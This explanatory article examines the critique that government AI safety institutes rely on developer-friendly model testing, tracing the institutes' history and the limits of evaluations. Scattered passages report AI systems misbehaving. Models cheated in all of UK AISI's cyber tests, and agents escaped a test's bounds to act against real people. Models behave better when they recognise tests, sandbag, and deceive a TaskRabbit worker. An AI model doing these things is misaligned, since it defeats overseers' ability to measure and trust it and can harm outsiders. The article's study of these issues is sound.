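# The critique that government AI safety institutes adopted a style of testing that favours developers

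## What the institutes do, and what the critique claims

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without the power to regulate it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other countries followed. The institutes are best known for testing models from leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mostly do this with the developer's consent, and often before the public can use the model.

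Critics think governments took on the wrong job, or at least started with the wrong one. They argue that testing models suits developers and drew effort away from liability (the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed), market structure (how many firms compete, and who controls the chips, data, cloud services and distribution they depend on) and the study of AI in actual use. Defenders reply that testing was the quickest way for governments to gain technical competence, and that companies did not choose it for them.

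Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it regulates the whole EU AI market too, so much of the critique does not apply to it.

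### The British and American institutes

The British institute, UK AISI, grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. It opened that November as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It now reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

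Legal power is what it lacks. In its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to unreleased models began with promises. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made them shortly before the November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) recounts. (The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies AI and society, and one of the main critics.)

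The American institute is much smaller and has faced more difficulties. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, a presidential directive required federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026), and that autumn the institute officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" is still the more useful name for following the debate, and the institute used it when signing its latest agreements with developers.

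The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The Associated Press also reported that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST still issues guidance under the centre's new name, including a draft on how to evaluate the extra ability that AI gives its users, which is open for comment until February 2027. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by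 House Science* (2026).

CAISI's access to models is also voluntary. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release and build on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Associated Press story compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and then sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can set binding standards, and neither has the legal power to stop a developer from releasing a model after a worrying test.

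The institutes also work together. Technical experts from nine countries and the EU planned to meet for the first time as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They aimed to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety", as quoted in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The group was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and emphasises measurement and evaluation, the work that critics complain about.

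### One test from start to finish

That activity is model-level evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, apart from any particular product or setting. UK AISI's tests of hacking ability are a good example, partly because the institute has written about them at length.

Testers start from a risk, then find tasks that stand in for it. The founding document set out four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse (including cyber-attack), effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. For cyber-attack, testers have mainly used two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small, deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a long series of steps in a simulated computer network, as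 an actual intruder would. Institutes can also use tasks written by others. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of test tasks on chemistry risks, through a partnership with the American centre.

Testers then need access to the model. If it is not yet public, the developer has to grant them "pre-deployment access". According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, in 2024 this usually meant that testers could send the model prompts through a software interface but could not see its training data.

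To run the test, the testers connect the model to tools that let it type commands and run code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They also decide how long the model may keep trying. In *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of publications, staff report that raising the cap on computing changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and even how fast the field appears to be moving. So a score describes what a model can do with a certain amount of effort, and a more patient attacker might get more out of it. The sandbox can also fail. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

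Scoring depends on whether the model retrieves the hidden text. But models cheat, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a person or software has to check the record of what the model did before the score can be trusted. One resulting finding was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested in spring 2026, was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end.

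The testers report their findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards, and to government, which can warn the people who defend networks. They sometimes also publish their findings. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

Deployment-context research is the study of how an AI product behaves and affects people where it is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from a product, such as ChatGPT, which a company builds on the model and then adjusts. One of its suggestions was that UK AISI should study the AI Red Box, an AI system that the British government was piloting, and its effects on the people using it. Researchers might examine whether officials notice the tool's mistakes, whether they stop reading the documents it summarises, and who is harmed when a bad summary leads to a bad decision. Tests on a cyber range don't measure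 any of this.

### The critique as four premises

People often run several complaints about the institutes together. Spelled out, the combined argument looks like this:

1. Model testing became the institutes' main method.
2. Model testing favours developers.
3. It crowded out work on liability, on market structure and on AI in use.
4. Governments had other choices, and those choices were better.

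Someone can accept some of these premises without accepting the others. They could agree that testing dominates and suits the developers, but still think it was the best thing a government could have done in 2023 with a small team and no new law. Someone else could think testing is harmless in itself and object only to what governments neglected in the meantime.

"Favours developers" is ambiguous, and much of the critique's persuasiveness comes from shifting between three meanings. It might mean that developers originated the approach, because they were already testing their own models and governments copied them or took their advice. It might mean that developers control the terms of testing by deciding which models the institutes see, when, and with how much access. Or it might mean that developers benefit from the results, for instance because a government test reassures customers and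 makes stricter rules look unnecessary. A car maker benefits from a good crash rating even though it neither invented the crash test nor sets the speed of impact, so evidence that developers benefit is weak evidence that they originated or control the testing. A developer could also control the terms of a test and gain nothing from it, if the results embarrass the company.

None of these amounts to regulatory capture, which occurs only when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense.

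"Crowded out" has the same problem. Testing might have taken money and staff from other work, which could be checked in budgets. It might have taken political attention, so that ministers and summits focused on dangerous capabilities and had little time left for monopolies, which could be checked in agendas and speeches. Or it might have displaced other legal duties, if legislators wrote duties to test where they would otherwise have written duties to compensate, which could be checked in the drafting history of bills. Each version is a causal claim, so it needs some reason to think liability law would have changed without the testing, as well as evidence that testing grew while liability law did not change.

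The two critics cited most often for the combined argument each made only part of it. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute asserted that testing had become the dominant approach, that current practice serves companies better than the public or regulators, and that tests in context backed by statutory powers would be better. It did not discuss liability or competition. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that audits of AI systems entrench that power and displace structural remedies that would work better. But it made the main version of this argument in April 2023, before any AI safety institute existed.

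Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that were circulating by late 2024, though they are not critics themselves. Some analysts thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected subjects such as fairness and bias or national competitiveness. Some worried that the institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. The first complaint resembles the part of the critique about crowding out, and the second resembles the part about developer influence, but neither amounts to the full argument.

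### Is testing the institutes' main method?

The first premise is the easiest to settle, because the institutes have often described their own work. UK AISI's founding document lists evaluations first among three core functions, ahead of foundational research and information exchange. A year later, the institute summed up what it had built by pointing to its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Its current description of its work still lists pre-release testing of leading systems first. Araujo and colleagues, outside observers with little agenda of their own, placed safety evaluations "at the center" of all three first-wave institutes.

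Some evidence counts against the critique. The same founding document acknowledges that evaluations alone "are not sufficient" to make AI safe. It also promises tests of psychological harm, privacy and discrimination that would draw partly on usage data and incident reports after release. The institute has done some similar work. In 2025 it ran a large study of people who use chatbots for political information, and in 2026 it analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what the agents are doing.

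However, of the roughly forty posts that UK AISI listed between February and October 2026, only two come close to deployment-context research: the analysis of agent tools, and a pilot study of how far AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Most of the rest report model tests, tools for running them, or attacks on safeguards. Counting posts is a crude measure, because the work behind a post may take a week or a year, and it leaves out grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has pooled £27 million with outside partners and chosen 60 projects. This research isn't testing, but it is still about models rather than the people and institutions that use them.

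The premise therefore holds for Britain, as long as "main" isn't taken to mean "only". Four of the six tasks listed on the American centre's mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mention evaluations, so testing is clearly the main method there as well. But the centre's purpose has shifted. The focus areas NIST (2026) presented for CAISI in March were the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

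Some of CAISI's tests follow from that list, and the critique applies poorly to them. In 2026, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It needed nobody's permission, and the developers had no say in the terms.

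## Can testing a model show that a product is safe?

Even a test that no developer can influence doesn't directly show that a product is safe, because it measures a model rather than the product the public uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks that inferring a product's safety from a model's test results mostly fails. If it is right, a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and a developer that advertises one gets more credit than it deserves.

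### Three reasons for doubt

In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute gave three reasons why tests of models can't settle whether products are safe.

A developer can train a model on the questions testers will ask, so that a high score shows memory rather than ability. It can also choose the tests on which its model does well. Tests also cover some risks much better than others, and the institute thought they were especially bad at detecting harm to minority groups.

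The version that testers see may also differ from the version that people use. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features. If an institute tests a model in March, and in May the developer builds it into an assistant that can search the web and remember past conversations, the March results may no longer apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" problem, though it can happen without intent to deceive.

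Its remaining reason, which it presented as perhaps the most fundamental, was that safety depends on the setting and on the people using the system. When regulators assess a cancer drug or an aircraft engine, they know fairly well how people will use it and under what conditions, so they can weigh its benefits against its dangers. People might use a general-purpose model to draft wedding speeches or to summarise medical records. Judging whether it is safe with medical records would mean examining the clinic as well as the model. The comparison overstates a little how well regulators can predict a drug's use, since doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that no trial covered, though the doctor still knows what the drug is for.

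Money and access would fix some of these problems. Testers can keep their questions secret and write new ones, and a law could require developers to hand over the version they plan to sell. But even full access to a model won't show how clinic staff use its summaries when they are tired. Someone would have to observe them at the clinic or include clinic staff in a test.

### What sixteen experts said

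The Ada Lovelace Institute published the research behind the essay two months later, in *Under the radar?* (2024). Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 people between December 2023 and the following spring (the summary and the methods chapter give slightly different dates). They spoke to six academics, four people from companies that develop models, four from independent evaluation organisations, one consultant and one person from a government body. They asked what evaluation means, how people do it, where it falls short, and what should follow from the results.

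The interviewees came closest to agreeing that tests can show that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. The researchers attribute this view to 13 of the 16 interviewees, including all four independent evaluators and two of the four people from developers. Interviewees also found it hard to turn scores into risks. If a new model does better than its predecessor on a test of weapons knowledge, nobody can say how much more likely an attack has become. Companies that build products on other people's models have a similar difficulty, because often no existing test resembles their own use.

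Interviewees agreed less about whether this could change. Some doubted that anyone would ever define meaningful tests and pass marks except for very narrow uses. Others thought it possible with enough investment, and the footnotes cite one independent evaluator for both views. That evaluator suggested learning from aviation, where regulators define safety for each category of aircraft rather than for aircraft in general.

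Sixteen interviews can show the range of opinions in a field, but not how common each one is. They also covered the whole field of evaluation, much of it company and academic work, at a time when UK AISI was only a few months old.

The institute's claim that current testing serves companies best is important to the wider critique, but it has little support. *Safety first?* attributes the claim to "many evaluators", and the summary of the July study makes a similar point. But where the body of the study reports this view, among its findings on what to do with test results, the footnote cites only one person, an independent evaluator. The institute may have had other conversations in mind, since the essay mentions dozens of people.

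The researchers still recommended that governments invest in testing. They ranked three official uses by how workable they were at the time: exploring risks in general, then investigating a particular model or company, and last, licensing models before sale. This ranking is in tension with the institute's demand in May for powers to block a release, because a regulator would have had to base its decisions on tests that the institute's own researchers thought least ready for that purpose. The institute answered that legal powers would themselves push testing in a more useful direction.

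UK AISI concedes most of this criticism. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about a year after the institute opened, says the science is "too nascent" for tests to serve as certification. It warns that automated tests do not mirror real use and that nobody should base strong claims on them alone. It also calls for retesting after significant changes to a system, such as the addition of web search.

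But the same document lists public confidence among the benefits of independent testing, and a test can probably reassure the public only by working a little like a certificate. People who read that a government institute tested a chatbot may well assume that the chatbot passed, whatever the institute has written about the limits of its science. Developers can benefit from that misunderstanding even if they did nothing to cause it.

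### Is safety a property of a model?

Better tests might answer the objections described so far. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic one. They argued that whether an output does harm usually depends on its context, which the model usually lacks because an attacker can leave it out of the request. A model therefore can't refuse the harmful uses without also refusing harmless ones, so most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

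Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest case is the phishing email, which tricks someone into handing over a password or opening a dangerous file. A message might tell an accountant that an invoice is due by five o'clock and ask her to click on a link. The message is an ordinary reminder if the link leads to a supplier's payment page, but phishing if it leads to a fake login page. The words can be identical, and the model that writes them has no access to the page. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Counting how often a model fulfils requests for urgent messages with links would therefore measure almost nothing about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on the email scanners and lists of blocked addresses that already protect inboxes.

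They make much the same argument about disinformation. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for someone who then presents the summaries in a misleading way. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to bias or accidents. They say it makes sense to study models when the concern is people relying too much on bad legal or medical advice. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are bad however they are used. They originally included intimate images made without consent in this group, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented.

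Biological weapons are a harder case for them, but they treat the problem much like phishing. They say the information is already online and the difficulty lies in getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering.

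That argument is right about single facts but less convincing about sustained expert help. Phishing needs a malicious web page, which the model doesn't supply. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that an attack with a pathogen needs, among other things, a motive and a great deal of skill, and that the same person rarely has both. If a model has millions of users, a few of them will have the motive, and the model may be able to supply the skill they probably lack. Other obstacles would remain, including access to a laboratory, so the model is never the whole danger, but a good part of the danger would be present in every product built on it.

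Developers have acted on similar reasoning. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with weapons (quoted in Machine Herald, 2026).

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that refusing all requests for nude images can be a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing all requests for emails is not. Refusals can therefore be judged by how much legitimate use they prevent. Refusing to write emails would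 prevent an enormous amount, while refusing detailed help with a short list of pathogens would prevent little, though it would affect some vaccine researchers.

The testing that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended is close to what UK AISI does when it tests hacking ability, although critics cite them against the institutes. They wanted testers to stop asking whether anyone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes, and to find out what attackers can newly do, early enough for defenders to prepare. They also wanted third parties to lead this work. A developer that uses its own model to build the best possible attack may have to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product it can't fix, so it has a reason not to look. They were wary of some third parties as well, because until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups with a small number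 of funders.

### What a test can establish

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) point out that a model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much, so success sets a lower bound on its abilities. But failure doesn't set an upper bound, because somebody else might get more out of the same model with better instructions, extra training or better tools.

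Critics cite one set of tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When another team put the same model inside better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A government that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could, in principle, rule out some kinds of misuse if they were better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, for instance because they had a version without safeguards. But the two doubted that the tests of 2024 came close to meeting this condition. Testers lose most of their advantage if anyone can download the model.

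So an alarming result is much more informative than a reassuring one. Such testing suits a government that wants to warn people who defend networks, and so needs to know the minimum that attackers can now do, but it doesn't suit a minister who wants to tell the public that a product is safe.

Defenders also reply that testing the model is more efficient than inspecting every product. The Ada Lovelace Institute worried that one faulty model could cause failures in hundreds of applications, which is also a reason to test the model. A tester who finds the fault there can get the developer to fix it once, without inspectors having to find it again in each product.

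A fix to the model doesn't always reach everyone who uses it. The institute's researchers note that a company can unintentionally undo safeguards when it trains the model further for its own purposes, and copies that people have already downloaded stay unchanged. Testing the model also misses faults that begin in the product built on it. If a clinic's software gives the model the wrong patient's file, the summary will describe the wrong patient even if the model summarizes the file perfectly.

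### One failure in 10,000

A made-up example shows how much a safety estimate depends on how test results are applied to a product. Suppose a model fails, by giving a dangerously wrong answer to a medical question, in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations, and a company puts it into a product that handles 10 million conversations a day. To get the expected number of failures, one divides the conversations into groups, multiplies each group's size by its failure rate, and adds the results. The test supplies only one rate, so the simplest assumption is that every conversation resembles those in the test.

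| The product's conversations | Calculation | Expected failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| All resemble the test | 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One in 10 is in a language the testers barely covered, with 1 failure in 1,000 | 9,000,000 ÷ 10,000 + 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 | 1,900 |
| One in 20 uses a new tool for reading documents, with 1 failure in 200 | 9,500,000 ÷ 10,000 + 500,000 ÷ 200 | 3,450 |
| All resemble the test, but a filter stops 9 failures in 10 | 1,000 ÷ 10 | 100 |

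Even in the first row, a model that gets 99.99% of conversations right harms or endangers a thousand people a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the product helps and where they would have gone for advice without it, and the test can't measure either.

In the second and third rows, a small share of unusual conversations produces most of the failures. Some evidence supports the language case. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural settings, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The last row shows that a product can also be safer than the model inside it, so a bad test result for a model doesn't mean that every product built on it is unsafe.

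Running more tests reduces the uncertainty due to chance. If the testers held 10,000 conversations and saw one failure, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 25 to about 5,600 failures a day in the product. If they held a million conversations and saw 100 failures, it would narrow to between about 810 and 1,220. But the interval applies only to conversations like those in the test, so even a billion of them would not show the testers that the document tool had raised the true figure to 3,450.

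Averages also mislead when the user is hostile. Suppose a failure means giving weapons help that the model should have refused, again once in 10,000 tries. If attempts are independent, someone who writes a program to ask repeatedly has a 63% chance of success within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 30,000. A safeguard that almost always works for ordinary users would only delay this one. That is why institutes that test safeguards try to break them instead of sampling typical conversations, and why their results reveal little about how often typical conversations go wrong.

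### How well tests have predicted behaviour in use

Researchers at OpenAI now make the same complaint as the critics. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that most tests before release give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because the tests cover too little, they don't represent real conversations, and models can generally recognise them as tests.

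To address this, they build the test from real use. They take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. Then they count the failures. In the made-up example, they would no longer have to guess how many conversations are in each language, because the sample already contains the languages in roughly the right proportions.

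The method worked fairly well. It correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *The Core Methodology*, a summary of the study, gives the median error of the forecasts as a factor of 1.5. If the method forecast 1,000 failures a day, the true figure would fall between about 670 and 1,500 roughly half the time. The method did much better than the tests with deliberately difficult questions that the researchers compared it with.

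Tests before release can tell us much about a product if the testers know how people use it, so these results count against the strongest version of the critique, which says that such tests tell us little. But the method relies on past conversations, which won't include the uses that a new ability makes possible, and a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't turn up in the sample. The method also predicts what the model will write, but not what people will then do. And it needs a large store of real conversations, which the developer has but a government institute usually doesn't.

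An institute can do a little of this without the developer's records. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. Its questions are modelled on how real users raise the subject, in five languages and in text and speech.

Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, the International AI Safety Report concluded that current techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. More than a hundred experts worked on the report, with support from over 30 countries and international bodies, so campaigners are no longer the only people raising this concern.

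OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company gave some of its staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let staff use the model again. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This supports studying systems in use, although here the developer did the studying, on its own premises and with its own employees.

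Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. If a model behaves better when it notices it is being tested, the measured failure rate will be too low, and more tests of the same kind will repeat the error. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's press release for the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 15 models, the ability to tell the two apart rose steadily with size.

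There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described an experiment in which his team removed a model's reasoning about being in a test. The model then covertly misbehaved more often.

*Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), written by someone who had spent six months building these tests full time, questions whether the problem is so large. It argues that the leading models are not especially aware of tests, and that people often mistake other odd behaviour for a consistent ability to spot them. The disagreement is hard to resolve, partly because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a recent case of this.

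When a model can recognise a test, the institutes' clean results lose more value than their findings that it can do something. The model can hide a bad habit or deliberately fail at a task it is able to do, so a clean result is even less reassuring. Success is harder to fake. If the model breaks into a simulated network, and someone has checked that it didn't cheat, then it has that ability, whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

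## Did developers choose this approach?

Governments settled on model tests even though these may be better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Many people suspect that developers made the choice.

The suspicion that developers chose this approach contains four claims: that they invented the method, that they lobbied for it, that they accepted it when governments asked, and that they supplied the people who built the institutes. The third is much milder than the others. It is also hard to reconcile with the second, because governments would not need to ask for something that developers had already been requesting.

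To show that developers invented the method, a critic would need papers or tests by developers' staff that predate everyone else's. To show that developers lobbied for it, the critic would need a request made before the government's decision, and ideally evidence that officials acted on it. A company's praise for a policy that ministers have already announced isn't evidence that the company lobbied for it. To show that developers accepted the method, the critic would need accounts of the meetings that establish who asked whom. Staff moves are easy to document, but a former OpenAI researcher could only have chosen an institute's method if it was still undecided when she joined.

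### Who came up with the tests

Government scientists were testing AI products before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, NIST published results for more than a hundred face recognition systems from a range of companies. It ran the software on stored photographs, not in the airports or police stations where such systems are used, and critics of the institutes dislike this kind of testing. But the results didn't flatter the vendors, since many of the systems worked much better for some demographic groups than for others.

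*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) held up those tests as an example for other governments. It proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people. Jess Whittlestone was then at a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, and Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously been OpenAI's policy director. A developer's co-founder helped make this proposal more than two years before the first institute opened, which looks like good evidence that the idea came from industry.

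But much of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal concerns systems already on the market. Governments would test these for bias, keep a national record of the harm they caused, and track which industries were adopting them. One suggested pilot project would monitor how much of the talent, data and computing power each organisation controls, which is close to what critics now mean by market structure. A footnote also rules out privileged access, so officials would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, whereas the institutes test unreleased models.

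Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund their own measurement schemes, which would serve narrow commercial interests. Governments did act, but critics say the testing they funded serves much the same interests.

Others besides industry also wanted governments to monitor AI. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which later criticised the AI safety institutes, published *Keeping an eye on AI*, a study of how governments could monitor both the development and the deployment of foundation models (the large, general models behind chatbots). The disagreement was over what governments should look at.

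The closer precursor to the institutes' tests is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), in which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed testing whether a model could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether it was inclined to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have, including hacking, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, and spreading copies of itself. They wanted to test models as well as particular uses because a sufficiently dangerous model could do harm even in a use that looked harmless.

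Of the paper's 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one (Clark again) at Anthropic. The other eight were at universities and non-profits. One of them was Whittlestone, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The ideas had been circulating for a few months before the paper appeared. Its acknowledgements mention two events in February 2023, including a one-day workshop on dangerous capabilities that Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise.

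UK AISI's founding document, published six months after the paper, shares much with it. Of the four areas the document lists for early tests, only effects on society are mostly missing from the paper. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend heavily on social, political and economic forces, arguing that testing a model reveals less about them. Critics of the institutes would agree with that reasoning, but object that governments then spent most of their effort on risks that model tests can assess.

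ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, ran some of the earliest tests of this type. Before the developers widely released GPT-4 and Claude, the team checked whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. In one exercise it had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers separately examined how well GPT-4 could hack and whether it could buy certain chemicals. However, the non-profit's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, and his team could test unreleased models only because their developers let it.

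The claim that developers invented this approach is about half right. Their staff did much of the work of inventing dangerous-capability testing and wrote most of its best-known early statement, working with researchers at non-profits and universities. But NIST, a public laboratory, had for years been measuring products outside the settings in which they are used, so developers did not invent that practice. The institutes may have been sensible to borrow from industry, because in early 2023 few people outside the companies had access to a model worth testing in this way.

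### How Britain came to test models

In April 2023, ministers launched the British taskforce that later became UK AISI. They presented it as a way to help the country build and adopt AI, according to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, and it did not start out as a testing body. Ministers promised to prioritise safety and reliability, but the reason they gave, as quoted by Business Connect Magazine, was that the public and business needed enough trust to adopt the technology with confidence.

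Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, advised the prime minister on the taskforce's development until it had a chair. He had interviewed Whittlestone and Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, on his podcast about their 2021 proposal, so he knew the idea well. That makes influence possible, but it doesn't show that he recommended the idea or that his recommendation was needed.

On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and that the three men agreed to work closely with the taskforce. It doesn't mention access to unreleased models.

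TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account twenty months later. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that autumn and got each of them to agree to let the government test their latest models before release. On 12 June he told a technology conference that the companies had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes.

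The timing in this account is odd, because the declaration that fits the description, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or one of the magazine's sources may have merged two conversations. The discrepancy is small, but the account of who raised what depends partly on unnamed people's memories of a private meeting, and people in government had some reason to remember the prime minister taking the initiative.

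The two sides had negotiated the wording of the promise but not the technical details, and officials later asked for the models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. The companies considered that out of the question, and the government dropped the request. This makes the account more believable, because officials would have been unlikely to start with a request the companies would never accept if the companies had designed the arrangement themselves.

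However, the companies gave up little by agreeing to tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let ARC Evals test their models, and nobody had yet defined the terms of the tests Sunak was asking for.

The executives also influenced what Sunak worried about. In his June speech he said that the pioneers of AI were warning of extreme risks, and gave this as a reason for Britain to lead on safety. On the available accounts, developers helped persuade him that powerful models were dangerous, and he proposed testing them. He might have proposed a different remedy if the most famous people in the industry had spent that spring warning about monopolies instead.

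The taskforce's official purpose changed over the summer. In June, when the UK Government named the investor Ian Hogarth as its chair, Sunak spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development". On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. The same statement lists the evaluation of model capabilities among the areas where the government hoped the coming summit would find opportunities for joint research. By the time delegates reached Bletchley Park in November, Britain had been committed to testing for months. The summit brought the policy to an international audience and made the taskforce permanent.

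### How the United States came to test models

The American government also consulted the companies early. On 4 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the Downing Street meeting, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met senior officials in Washington. The White House list of those present is evidence of how much access the companies had, but not of what anyone asked for.

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. An executive order that October directed NIST to write guidance on testing and required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. Developers couldn't decline to report, but the order didn't give NIST a right to test their models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

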